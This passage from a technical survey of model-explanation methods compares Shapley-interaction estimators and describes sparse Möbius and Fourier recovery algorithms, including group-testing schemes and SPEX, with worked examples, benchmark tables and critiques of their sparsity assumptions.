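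| {1,3} and {2} | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and −0.25 | 0.25 |
| {2,3} and {1} | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and −0.25 | 0.25 |

Shapley values depend only on the odd half. Here that half is symmetric in the three features, so each scores 0.7. With paired masks, the regression splits into two fits, one for each half, so the even half cannot affect the estimated Shapley values. Going from an odd order to the next even one therefore leaves those estimates unchanged, as *PolySHAP* had conjectured.

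The pairwise SII, by contrast, depends only on the even half, because swapping kept and removed features changes the sign of a marginal contribution but not of a pair's discrete derivative. An estimator that discards the even half would score every pair as zero. Pairing the masks still helps with pairs, because it keeps single-feature effects and three-way parity terms out of their fit.

### OddSHAP

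OddSHAP, which Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues built on this result, fits only the odd half. It uses parity terms because a parity term is odd exactly when its group has an odd number of members, whereas AND terms mix the two halves. It uses a tree model fitted to the same outputs to choose which larger groups to include, and it fits one unknown for every ten masks. With 101 features and 11,126 masks, it can include 1,012 larger groups, compared with 166,650 possible triples.

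The table compares the mean squared errors of Shapley values estimated by OddSHAP, order-3 PolySHAP, and LeverageSHAP, an improved version of KernelSHAP without interactions. All three use paired masks.

| Data | n | Masks | LeverageSHAP | PolySHAP, order 3 | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 14 | 1,440 | 0.000077 | 0.000080 | 0.000046 |
| Real estate | 15 | 1,722 | 0.00034 | 0.00000032 | 0.00000051 |
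| Cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 0.000032 | 0.000040 | 0.0000042 |
| Health survey (NHANES) | 79 | 5,864 | 0.00062 | – | 0.000058 |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 0.75 | – | 0.13 |

A full order-3 fit for the cancer data has 4,525 unknowns, about twice the number of masks, which probably explains why PolySHAP did no better there than a fit without interactions. OddSHAP's advantage was smallest on the film reviews, the only dataset in the table where the model is a neural network.

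With pairing, m masks provide only m/2 independent observations. Fumagalli and colleagues note that pairing could therefore do worse than ordinary sampling, although it did better on every dataset in their comparison at 10,000 masks.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) also chooses the masks adaptively. It models the odd half as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, and runs the pair of masks that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. It also produces only single-feature scores.

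### Error guarantees

Most of these methods converge to the right scores as the number of masks grows, but few come with an accuracy guarantee for a fixed number of masks.

| Method | Converges to | Guarantee at a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP-IQ, consistent | SII for pairs, conjectured above | None |
| KernelSHAP-IQ, inconsistent | Faith-Shap for pairs at order 2 | None |
| GEM-FIX | Möbius coefficients, if the penalty vanishes | None |
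| FIxLIP | Weighted Banzhaf scores for pairs | Variance of the estimated fitting error |
| PolySHAP | Shapley values | Total fitting error |
| OddSHAP | Shapley values | None |

FIxLIP's guarantee is weak because its masks are not independent. Combining 2,048 image masks with 1,024 caption masks produces about two million outputs, but the variance bound is no better than for 683 independent masks.

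PolySHAP's guarantee also covers Faith-Shap, because both methods solve the same regression. If the analyst draws each mask in proportion to its leverage, a measure of its influence on the fit, the total error is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible with probability 1 − δ. The required number of masks grows as p·log(p/δ) + p/(εδ). For pairs among 100 features, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about a million masks, up to an unspecified constant factor. If the model has no interactions above order k, the smallest possible error is zero, so the fit is exact. The experiments draw all mask sizes equally often, which matches the leverage only for a fit without interactions.

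None of these guarantees gives an error bar for an individual interaction, whereas SHAP-IQ can estimate one from its own samples. An analyst can run the model on extra masks and check how well the regression predicts the outputs, but good predictions do not ensure accurate scores when the regression's columns overlap.

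## Recovering sparse AND interactions by group testing, 2024 to 2026

Regression needs a column for every candidate group, or 166,667,500 columns for groups of up to three among 1,000 features. If only 50 of those groups have a non-zero Möbius coefficient, nearly all the columns are useless. An analyst can instead search for the 50 groups without listing every candidate.

### Pooled blood tests

Robert Dorfman proposed group testing in 1943 as a way to test soldiers for syphilis by mixing their blood samples. If the mixture tests negative, a single test has cleared everyone in the pool. With 1,000 soldiers and one infection, repeatedly testing half of the soldiers who might still be infected finds the infected one in ten tests.

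In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to interactions. The model's output for a mask is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all groups whose features the mask keeps. Suppose a model has only one non-zero coefficient, for a group of three unknown features out of 1,000. Removing a block of features brings the output to zero if the block contains any of the three, and changes nothing otherwise. Each model call therefore tests a whole block for the three features, just as a pooled blood test checks a group of soldiers for infection.

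With several groups, the output is a sum instead of a yes or no. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* that if each call revealed only whether any group survived, the number of calls would have to grow exponentially with group size.

### Splitting the groups into bins

For "Her acting never fails to impress", Kang and colleagues computed the Möbius coefficients of a BERT sentiment classifier and kept the four largest as an illustration. These are −0.80 for "never", −0.96 for "fails", 0.87 for those two words together, and 2.59 for "never", "fails" and "impress" together. The splitting method of Erginbas and colleagues can find these coefficients from the model's outputs alone.

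The output for the full sentence is 1.70, the sum of all four coefficients. Without "never", the output is −0.96, the sum for the groups that don't contain the word, so the groups that do contain it add up to 1.70 + 0.96 = 2.66. One extra call splits the groups into two bins and gives the sum of each.

Splitting on "fails" as well produces four bins and takes four masks in total.

| Words removed | Output | Bins included in the output |
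|---|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 0 | neither word |
| "never" | −0.96 | neither word, only "fails" |
| "fails" | −0.80 | neither word, only "never" |
| none | 1.70 | all four |

From the table, the bin sums are 0 for neither word, −0.96 for only "fails", −0.80 for only "never" and 1.70 + 0.96 + 0.80 = 3.46 for both. The algorithm discards the bin that sums to zero, which rules out all 16 subsets of the other four words at once.

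The algorithm then runs a pooled test, removing "Her", "acting" and "to" together. The output stays at 1.70, so the groups containing any of these words add up to zero, and the algorithm discards them too. Only "impress" is left to check, which takes one call for each of the three surviving bins.

| Words kept | Output | Coefficients located |
|---|---|---|
| "fails" | −0.96 | "fails": −0.96 |
| "never" | −0.80 | "never": −0.80 |
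| "never", "fails" | −0.89 | pair: −0.89 + 0.96 + 0.80 = 0.87; triple: 3.46 − 0.87 = 2.59 |

The search takes eight calls instead of 64, mostly because the pooled test ruled out three words in one call. Pooling exactly those three was lucky, but in a long text with few important words, most pools will contain none of them, so a single call can rule out the whole pool.

### Choosing all the masks in advance

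The 2024 method, the Sparse Möbius Transform (SMT), is non-adaptive, meaning it fixes every mask before the first model call. The calls can therefore all run in parallel, but their results can't be used to choose which bins to split further, so SMT requires another test for whether a bin contains one group or several.

SMT does this by recomputing each bin's sum with extra features removed. If the bin holds a single group, removing a feature either leaves the sum unchanged or brings it to zero, and the pattern of zeros identifies the group's members. In the example, the bin for "never" and "fails" has a sum of 3.46, which drops to 0.87 without "impress". Since 0.87 is neither 3.46 nor 0, the bin must hold more than one group.

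SMT separates them by sorting the same groups into different bins. Splitting on "to" and "impress" puts the triple in a bin by itself, with a sum of 2.59. Subtracting 2.59 from the original bin's sum of 3.46 leaves 0.87, the only coefficient remaining in that bin. The algorithm repeats this subtraction, called peeling, until it has located every group.

For the six-word sentence, the two sets of bins need eight masks, and the model runs seven times on each mask, once as it is and once with each word removed. That makes 56 calls, barely fewer than the 64 needed to run every subset. The method becomes efficient when n is large and the groups are small, because pooled removals, which remove several words at once, can then replace the single ones. If the group is one unknown word out of six, three pooled removals identify it. For groups of at most d features, the number of removals per mask grows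 as d·log n instead of n, and with s non-zero coefficients the total number of calls grows as s·d·log n.

Kang and colleagues prove that SMT recovers every coefficient exactly with a probability that approaches 1 as s and n grow. The proof assumes that the s groups are chosen uniformly at random from all groups of at most d features, which is a strange model of a real classifier. With 1,000 features and d = 3, 99.7% of the candidates are triples, so a random selection of 50 would usually contain no single-feature effects. The groups in a real sentence also overlap, as the four in the example do. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that words with strong pairwise interactions are likely to reappear in important triples, and they expect that a more specialised algorithm could exploit this overlap.

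### Letting each output decide the next mask

In February 2026, Erginbas and colleagues published two algorithms that need no assumption about where the non-zero coefficients lie. Both are adaptive, meaning that earlier outputs determine later masks.

The Fully-Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transform (FASMT) follows one bin at a time until it has isolated a coefficient. It chooses its tests with a group-testing procedure that Frank Hwang published in 1972. The procedure divides the features into d blocks, tests each block, and keeps halving any block that contains a member of the group until it finds that member. FASMT subtracts every coefficient it has found from all later outputs, so it needs only one call to split the next bin. The number of calls grows as s·d·log(n/d), but they must run one after another.

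The Partially-Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transform (PASMT) splits all the bins in parallel, using a fixed list of tests that gives every group of at most d features a different pattern of results. Each round needs at most s calls, one per surviving bin, and the number of rounds doesn't depend on s. This approach adds a factor of d to the number of calls, for a total of s·d²·log(n/d).

The table gives the formulas' values for n = 1,000, s = 50 and d = 3, using base-2 logarithms and omitting constant factors. It includes Chris Wendler and colleagues' 2021 adaptive algorithm, which does not use the limit on group size.

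| Method | Formula for calls | Value | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendler's algorithm | s·n | 50,000 | many |
| SMT | s·d·log n | 1,495 | 1 |
| PASMT | s·d²·log(n/d) | 3,771 | about 75 |
| FASMT | s·d·log(n/d) | 1,257 | about 1,257 |
| Lower bound for any deterministic algorithm | s·d·log(n/d)/log s | 223 | – |

The constants can change the ranking. SMT's proof uses three sets of bins, so with 64 bins in each and about 30 pooled removals, it would already need about 6,000 calls. For FASMT, Hwang's procedure takes at most 33 tests to identify a group of three among 1,000 features, so 50 groups take at most 1,651 calls. At a tenth of a second each, these calls take under three minutes.

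A counting argument gives the lower bound. Specifying 50 groups takes at least 1,257 bits. If the coefficients are whole numbers from 1 to 50, each output is a whole number between 0 and 2,500 and carries at most 12.3 bits. Any deterministic algorithm therefore needs at least 103 calls in the worst case, constants included. FASMT is within a factor of about log s of the best possible growth rate.

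For groups of bounded size, fewer calls can be enough. Bshouty and Mazzawi (2010) proved in *Optimal Query Complexity for Reconstructing Hypergraphs* that s·log n/log s calls suffice, up to a constant factor, even with all masks fixed in advance. However, *Learning Partitions using Rank Queries* (2024) notes that their proof shows only that such an algorithm exists, and that its number of calls grows exponentially with d.

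All these savings depend on s being small compared with the number of candidates. With 20 features and 2,000 non-zero coefficients for groups of up to five, FASMT's formula gives 20,000 calls, ignoring constant factors. Running every mask that keeps at most five features takes 21,700 calls and needs no search.

### When coefficients cancel

Discarding a bin is safe only if a sum of zero means the bin is empty. Erginbas and colleagues therefore assume that no set of non-zero coefficients adds up to zero. Their proofs need this only for sets that some sequence of tests could place in the same bin. The condition always holds if all coefficients are positive, and it holds with probability 1 if they are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

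Redundant features can violate this condition, though. In the review with two words of praise, say "good" and "great", the coefficients are 1 for each word and −1 for the pair. Removing "great" leaves the output at 1, so the bin of groups containing "great" has a sum of 1 − 1 = 0. The algorithm discards that bin and reports that only "good" matters. In a real network, the sum would probably be around 0.003 rather than exactly zero. That formally satisfies the condition, but the bin is still discarded if the analyst treats small sums as zero.

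Erginbas and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm could do without the condition.

### Tests on artificial functions and hypergraphs

Kang and colleagues tested SMT on artificial functions with up to n = 1,000 features and 100 non-zero coefficients at random locations. With 1,000 features, the version for groups of any size recovered all the coefficients perfectly from about 100,000 masks, and the number of masks it needed grew linearly with n, as the theory predicts. The version for small groups did not consistently reach zero error, possibly because it relies on group-testing results that describe the limit of very large n.

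Kang and colleagues also compared running times on functions with ten interactions of exactly five features each, and concluded that only SMT was practical for 100 or more features. SHAP-IQ and L1-penalized regression quickly became infeasible as n grew because both had to handle every group of five features.

Erginbas and colleagues tested their algorithms on hypergraphs, which are networks whose edges can join more than two nodes. Counting the edges that remain when only a subset of nodes is kept is equivalent to running a model on a mask, with each edge having a coefficient of 1. On random hypergraphs with positive weights, the number of calls both algorithms needed was close to the theoretical prediction.

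For FASMT, they also used nine digital circuits and nine metabolic networks.

| Data | Nodes (n) | Edges (s) | Largest edge (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits: gates joined by wires | 243 to 3,719 | 211 to 3,611 | 9 to 17 |
| Metabolic networks: compounds joined by reactions | 485 to 1,877 | 29 to 73 | 75 to 331 |

The edges in these networks overlap, which violates SMT's assumption of random locations, so these networks test what the newer method adds. An edge of 331 compounds is also far too large for any method that lists the candidate groups. But all the coefficients are positive and the simulated answers are exact, which makes these functions much easier than a neural network. Erginbas and colleagues did not test either algorithm on a machine-learning model.

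### Tests on trained models

Kang and colleagues tested whether real models are sparse by evaluating them on every mask for three tasks with about 20 features: breast cancer diagnosis with XGBoost, and sentiment analysis and multiple-choice questions with BERT-type models. A few thousand AND terms were enough to bring the faithfulness (R²) close to 1. That is a small fraction of the roughly one million masks for 20 features, but a sizeable fraction of the 32,768 masks for the multiple-choice task's 15-sentence passages.

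Kang and colleagues obtained these approximations by refitting the coefficients of the smallest groups, which doesn't show that the model's own Möbius coefficients are sparse. They warn that a function can have a good sparse approximation without having a sparse transform, and SMT searches for the transform.

They then ran SMT on the same kinds of task and compared its explanations with Shapley values, Banzhaf values and an additive regression, allowing each the same number of terms.

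| Task | Features | Result for SMT |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis, XGBoost | 30 | Much higher R² |
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | about 25 | Much higher R² |
| Multiple-choice questions, BERT | 15 sentences | Little better than the additive regression |

In the best cases, SMT's R² was about twice that of the Shapley and Banzhaf values. Kang and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice answers usually depended on a single sentence, which left little for interactions to explain. All the competing explanations were additive, so the experiment shows that interactions improve faithfulness, but not that SMT finds them better than other interaction methods do. SMT's results also depended partly on ordinary regression, which re-estimated the coefficients after SMT had chosen the groups.

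### Noise and small coefficients

Exact recovery requires noiseless outputs and coefficients that are exactly zero outside the s groups. The sentence about the acting satisfies this only because Kang and colleagues deleted the other coefficients, including one of −0.75, almost as large as the −0.80 they kept for "never". If they had kept all the coefficients, few bins would sum to exactly zero, and FASMT would keep splitting bins that contain nothing important.

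Treating small sums as zero can instead discard large coefficients that nearly cancel. If the algorithm splits on "impress" before "fails", the coefficients −0.80 and 0.87 end up in the same bin and sum to 0.07, so a threshold of 0.1 would discard both. Errors can also spread, because FASMT subtracts each estimated coefficient from later outputs. Erginbas and colleagues leave noise to future work and suggest that noise-tolerant group testing could help, particularly with PASMT.

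SMT has a noise-tolerant version with the same growth rate of s·d·log n. Its proof assumes that all non-zero coefficients have the same absolute value and that each bin sum has independent random noise of the same size. Kang and colleagues say that in practice it is enough that no important coefficient is too small. They tested this version with 500 features, 500 coefficients and 1,000 pooled removals, and report the results only as curves. If each of the three sets had 512 bins, the test would have used about 1.5 million outputs.

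The assumption about noise is more favourable than it looks. A bin sum combines outputs with alternating signs and can include as many outputs as there are bins. With 512 bins, independent errors in the outputs can therefore grow about 23-fold. Small interactions also don't behave like independent noise, because the same ones affect many bins. In the abstract of the published version, Kang and colleagues describe the algorithms as "conceptualized in an idealized setting". In the later *SPEX* paper, they switch to parity terms, which do not amplify noise in this way, but a single AND term of d features becomes 2^d parity terms.

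## SPEX: sparse Fourier recovery for language models

Small errors in a model's outputs can obscure the coefficients that sparse Möbius algorithms are designed to find. Spectral Explainer, or SPEX, reduces this problem by searching for parity terms instead of AND terms. Kang and colleagues presented it at a machine-learning conference in July 2025 and tested it on texts of more than 1,000 words.

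### Parity terms and AND terms

The parity term of a group is +1 on masks that keep an even number of its members and −1 on masks that keep an odd number. Every value function is a weighted sum of these terms, one for each of the 2^n groups, including the empty one. The weight of a group S is its Fourier coefficient:

F(S) = the average of ν(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T| over all 2^n masks T

In the three-feature game, the outputs of the four masks that keep both or neither of features 1 and 2 sum to 3.6. The outputs of the other four masks sum to 1, so the Fourier coefficient for the pair {1,2} is (3.6 − 1)/8 = 0.325.

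| Group | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.575 |
| {1} and {2}, each | 0 | −0.325 |
| {3} | 0.5 | −0.325 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 0.325 |
| {1,3} and {2,3}, each | 0 | 0.075 |
| {1,2,3} | 0.6 | −0.075 |

The single features have negative coefficients although they raise the output, because keeping a feature changes its parity term from +1 to −1.

This game has only three AND terms, but all eight parity terms are nonzero. In general, an AND term of d features becomes 2^d parity terms, each 1/2^d as large, so a group of five gives 32 terms and a group of ten gives 1,024. In the other direction, a parity term of five features becomes 32 AND terms with coefficients as large as 32. A function with few terms in one representation can therefore have many in the other, unless its groups are small.

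The Fourier representation is less sensitive to noise than the Möbius representation. The Möbius coefficient of a group of d features adds and subtracts 2^d outputs, so independent errors of size σ in those outputs produce an error of 2^(d/2) × σ in the coefficient, or 5.7σ for a group of five. A Fourier coefficient is an average of outputs, so its error shrinks as the number of outputs grows.

Parity terms are also orthogonal, meaning the product of two different ones averages to zero over all masks. In a regression on random masks, the parity columns for overlapping groups such as {1,2} and {1,2,3} are therefore uncorrelated, unlike their AND columns. Leaving out a parity term raises the mean squared error by the square of its coefficient and leaves the best coefficients for the other terms unchanged.

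With exact coefficients, an explanation's faithfulness (R²) is therefore the sum of its squared coefficients divided by the sum of all squared coefficients, excluding the empty group's coefficient from both sums. In the three-feature game, the three single-feature terms give an R² of 0.72. Adding the term for {1,2} raises it to 0.96.

### Converting Fourier coefficients into other scores

Once SPEX has the Fourier coefficients, it can compute the other scores without more model calls. The table gives the formulas from Kang and colleagues for a group S with s members. R is any group that contains S, including S itself, and r is the size of R.

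| Score of S | Formula |
|---|---|
| Banzhaf interaction index | (−2)^s × F(S) |
| Shapley interaction index | (−2)^s × sum of F(R)/(r − s + 1), over groups R for which r − s is even |
| Möbius coefficient | (−2)^s × sum of F(R), over all R |

For example, the Shapley value of feature 1 is −2 × (−0.325 − 0.075/3) = 0.7. The Möbius coefficient of {1,2} is 4 × (0.325 − 0.075) = 1.

The factor (−2)^s also multiplies errors. If the Fourier coefficient of a group of five is off by 0.01, its Banzhaf score is off by 0.32. SPEX avoids amplifying noise during the search, but computing scores for large groups brings some of the amplification back.

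### Sorting the groups into bins

Suppose a model with four features has two non-zero Fourier coefficients, 3 for {1,2} and −1 for {4}. SPEX has to find both groups from the model's outputs.

SPEX first gives each feature a random label of b bits. With b = 2, suppose features 1 to 4 have the labels 01, 10, 11 and 01. A group's label has a 1 in each position where an odd number of its members have a 1, so {1,2} has the label 11 and {4} has the label 01. Groups with the same label share a bin.

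The labels also determine 2^b masks, one for each subset of the b label positions. Each mask keeps the features whose labels have an odd number of 1s in those positions.

| Positions chosen | Features kept | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 2 |
| second | 1, 3, 4 | −2 |
| first | 2, 3 | −4 |
| both | 1, 2, 4 | 4 |

Groups in the same bin have identical parity terms on these four masks, so the outputs determine only the sum of their coefficients. The parity term of {1,2} is +1, −1, −1 and +1, so its bin sums to (2 + 2 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3. The bin of {4} sums to (2 + 2 − 4 − 4)/4 = −1, and the other two bins sum to zero.

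Each bin could contain any of four groups, which for label 11 are {3}, {1,2}, {2,4} and {1,3,4}. To find the right one, SPEX runs the model on shifted versions of the masks. Shifting by feature 1 removes that feature from every mask that kept it and adds it to every mask that did not. This reverses the sign of each coefficient whose group contains feature 1.

| Bin | Original sum | Shifted by feature 1 | Shifted by feature 3 | Group found |
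|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 01 | −1 | −1 | −1 | {4} |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 11 | 3 | −3 | 3 | {1,2} |

The sum in bin 11 changes sign for feature 1 but not for feature 3, so it must come from {1,2}, the only candidate that contains feature 1 without feature 3. The sum in bin 01 changes sign for neither feature, so it must come from {4}, the only candidate there that contains neither. The search takes 12 model calls instead of 16.

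If feature 4 had the label 11, both groups would be in the same bin. The bin's three sums would be 2, −4 and 2, and the change in size from 2 to 4 would show that the bin held more than one group. SPEX therefore uses three independent sets of labels. If another set isolates {1,2}, SPEX subtracts that group's contributions of 3, −3 and 3 from the shared bin. This leaves −1, −1 and −1, which identify {4}.

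### An error-correcting code for the signs

In a real model, every bin also contains many small coefficients, which disturb the sums and can make a sign come out wrong. Shifting by one feature at a time would take n shifts, and a single wrong sign would add or remove a member of the group.

SPEX solves both problems with a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code from digital communications. The code adds check bits to a message so that the receiver can correct up to t wrong bits. Here, the message is n bits that show which features belong to the group. Each check bit corresponds to a shift by a chosen set of features, and the shift flips the sign of the bin's sum if the group contains an odd number of those features. With 100 features and t = 5, 40 shifts are enough.

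The model's outputs provide only the check bits, so SPEX fills in the message with zeros. The decoder then treats each member of the group as an error, along with each misread sign. Decoding is certain to succeed if there are at most t errors in total. With t = 5, SPEX is certain to identify a group of three even if two of the 40 signs are wrong, but a group of five only if all 40 are right.

The sign of a sum close to zero is unreliable, so SPEX also tries reversing the most doubtful signs. It accepts a group only if the group's label matches the bin and its sign pattern closely matches the observed sums. It then estimates the group's coefficient by averaging over the shifts, subtracts it from the group's bin in every set of labels, and tries to decode the changed bins again. This process, called message passing, ends when SPEX finds no more groups.

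*A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (2013) had already used SPEX's basic approach, combining bins with repeated subtraction, for the same transform. It proved that the algorithm almost always succeeds when the non-zero coefficients are few and in random locations. SPEX builds on a 2014 successor, but Kang and colleagues report that the original version of that algorithm failed on every problem they studied. They made many changes and left the theoretical analysis to future work, so SPEX has no guarantee that it will recover the important interactions of a real model.

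### How many model calls SPEX needs

The number of calls is approximately

C × 2^b × t × log₂(n)

where C is the number of label sets. Kang and colleagues use C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, for which the formula gives about 25,500 calls for 100 features and 38,300 for 1,000. The actual numbers are higher because BCH codes come only in certain lengths and SPEX also needs the unshifted masks. With 100 features, it uses 40 shifts and one unshifted version, which makes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 calls.

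| b | Bins per label set | Calls, n = 100 | Calls, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1,968 | 2,688 |
| 6 | 64 | 7,872 | 10,752 |
| 8 | 256 | 31,488 | 43,008 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 features increases the number of calls by only 37%. If each call takes a tenth of a second, running them one after another takes 52 minutes for 100 features and 72 minutes for 1,000. SPEX chooses all its masks in advance, so the calls can also run in parallel, which takes less time.

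The number of calls depends much more on how many coefficients matter. With 256 bins and 100 important coefficients, each coefficient has a 68% chance of being alone in its bin in a given label set, and a 97% chance of being alone in at least one of the three sets. With 500 important coefficients, the chance of being alone in at least one set falls to 37%, and SPEX has to uncover most of them by subtraction. Increasing b by one doubles the number of calls.

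### Faithfulness on reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks in early 2025.

| Task | Model | Features | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: classify film reviews | DistilBERT | 8 to 2,047 words | 160 |
| HotpotQA: combine facts from several Wikipedia articles | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8 to 127 sentences | 100 |
| DROP: count, add or sort facts from a passage | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 32 to 1,023 words | 100 |

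For the two question-answering tasks, the value function measures how probable the model's original answer remains after masking. The next table gives the average R² on 10,000 random masks per input, with b = 8. The additive methods are LIME, which fits a sparse linear model, and Banzhaf values. Faith-Banzhaf, a regression on AND terms that weights all masks equally, was the best interaction method in each comparison.

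| Task and number of features | SPEX | Best additive method | Best interaction regression | Coefficients found by SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 (order 3) | 209 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 (order 2) | 150 |
| Sentiment, 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | – | 114 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – | 82 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) | 96 |
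| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 (order 2) | 79 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | 73 |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (order 2) | 77 |
| DROP, 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – | 57 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – | 36 |

SPEX was more faithful than the additive methods in every row. Its results against the interaction regressions were mixed, and it was slightly behind in three of the five rows that allow a comparison. On reviews of 32 to 63 words, adding pairs to an additive explanation raised R² from 0.68 to 0.90, and SPEX was only 0.03 higher.

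SPEX's main advantage is that it still runs on long inputs. Kang and colleagues did not run the interaction regressions on inputs with 64 or more features, but a pairwise regression should have been possible at 100 features, where it has only 5,051 unknowns and more than 31,000 masks to fit them. At 1,000 features, there are about 500,000 pairs, and ordinary regression would need far more masks than SPEX uses.

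The shortest reviews, with 8 to 15 words, had an R² of 1.00. That result means little, because for reviews of up to 14 words the budget exceeds the number of possible masks.

Shapley values had an R² of −17 on the longest reviews, which means their predictions were much worse than predicting the average output for every mask. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the full text, not to predict the output for other masks.

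R² also mainly measures how well an explanation predicts the model's output when about half the text is missing, because a random mask of a 1,000-word text nearly always keeps between 469 and 531 words. Suppose a text is masked by sentence instead, and one sentence adds 0.5 to the output, while ten others add 1 only if they are all present. A random mask keeps all ten about once in 1,024 times. An explanation that missed the ten-way interaction would still have an R² above 0.98, although that interaction supplies most of the output for the full text.

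### Removing features and matching human annotations

Kang and colleagues also used each explanation to choose the features whose removal should change the output most, then removed them. On inputs with 32 to 63 features, SPEX did about as well as the pairwise methods on Sentiment and better than all the other methods on DROP and HotpotQA. On longer inputs, it did better than the additive methods. The effects on the question-answering tasks were small, though. Plots on Kang and colleagues' conference poster show that removing three to seven features changed the value function by less than 1.5%.

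HotpotQA includes human annotations of the sentences needed to answer each question. One question asks for the release day of a magazine that nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award. One article names the award, which identifies the magazine as *TV Choice*, and another says the magazine goes on sale every Tuesday.

To compare explanations with the annotations, Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest groups from each method and averaged the share of each group's members that people had marked. SPEX scored higher than two third-order methods, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, at all three budgets.

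| Model calls | Advantage of SPEX |
|---|---|
| 1,344 | 8.8 percentage points |
| 5,376 | 9.2 percentage points |
| 21,504 | 6.2 percentage points |

In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest group of three was the three marked sentences. The average score is weaker evidence that SPEX finds the right combinations, because one marked sentence alone gets the same full score as a group of all three.

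*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026), co-written by Bin Yu, one of the developers of SPEX, raises a related objection. The annotations are a flat list of relevant text, whereas SPEX reports how parts of the text combine, so agreement between them does not show that people can understand the interactions. The paper also criticises the small number of datasets and the lack of evidence that the explanations lead to useful action.

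### The trolley problem

The closest thing to such evidence is a case study of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever does no good and might strain a muscle. Asked whether "You should not pull the lever" is true or false, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

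Kang and colleagues defined the value function as the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". These words are typical of the original problem, so the model may have been responding to the familiar version instead of the new one.

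A later article, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), describes a test of this explanation. Replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the error rate to nearly zero. This supports SPEX's explanation over SHAP's. The evidence would be stronger if replacing only "pulling" and "lever", or four other words, had failed to help.

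The explanation did not apply to another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. Its strong interactions included the three words "you haven't yet" in the last sentence. Removing that sentence raised its accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to explain why LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that takes images and text, described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball. SPEX found positive interactions between patches showing the dog and patches showing the ball. Patches showing different parts of the dog had negative interactions, which suggests the model needed only some of them to recognise the dog.

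### Are language models really sparse?

SPEX assumes that a value function is sparse, meaning few of its Fourier coefficients are large, and low-degree, meaning the large ones belong to small groups. The faithfulness results partly support this. On reviews with more than 1,000 words, an average of 82 coefficients explained 71% of the variance.

This evidence is partly circular. SPEX has only 768 bins and can reliably decode only groups of up to five features, so it would return a short list of small groups for any model, and the list's length is not evidence of sparsity. The R² is better evidence because it comes from masks that SPEX had not used. But an R² of 0.71 leaves 29% of the variance unexplained, and on DROP passages of 256 to 511 words SPEX left more than half unexplained. The unexplained variance could come from a few large coefficients that SPEX missed, thousands of small ones,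 or interactions among many words.

The number of coefficients that SPEX found fell from 209 for reviews of 16 to 31 words to 82 for the longest ones. R² fell over the same range, so SPEX may have missed more coefficients in longer reviews, which are not necessarily simpler.

Butler and colleagues found that about 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of a much larger fit to a sentiment model and an image-captioning model. This shows that the larger fit was sparse, but it only approximated the models.

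Other evidence does not depend on SPEX. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that a neural network has relatively few important AND terms under three conditions:

- The high-order derivatives of its output with respect to the inputs are zero.
- It becomes more confident as more of the input is visible.
- Its confidence does not drop much when part of the input is missing.

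The first condition rules out much of the complexity at issue. The third condition is doubtful for a task like HotpotQA, where removing one sentence can make the question unanswerable. The result also concerns AND terms, and 50 of these with three features each can produce up to 400 parity terms.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues pooled the interactions from many inputs to language models and found that a small fraction were large and most were close to zero. This is more direct evidence of sparsity, but only among the few pieces of each text that they selected in advance. The exhaustive tests on about 20 features, where a good fit took a few thousand AND terms, are impossible for a 1,000-word text, so sparsity at that length remains an assumption.

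### When SPEX fails

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the model is not sparse. If there are too many large coefficients, every bin contains several groups, and SPEX cannot isolate one to subtract. A single AND term with ten members can cause trouble because it has 1,024 Fourier coefficients, more than the 768 bins, and each is only about a thousandth the size of the original term. A low R² on new masks indicates that the explanation is incomplete, but a high R² does not guarantee that the explanation includes every interaction that matters for the full text, as the example of the ten sentences shows.

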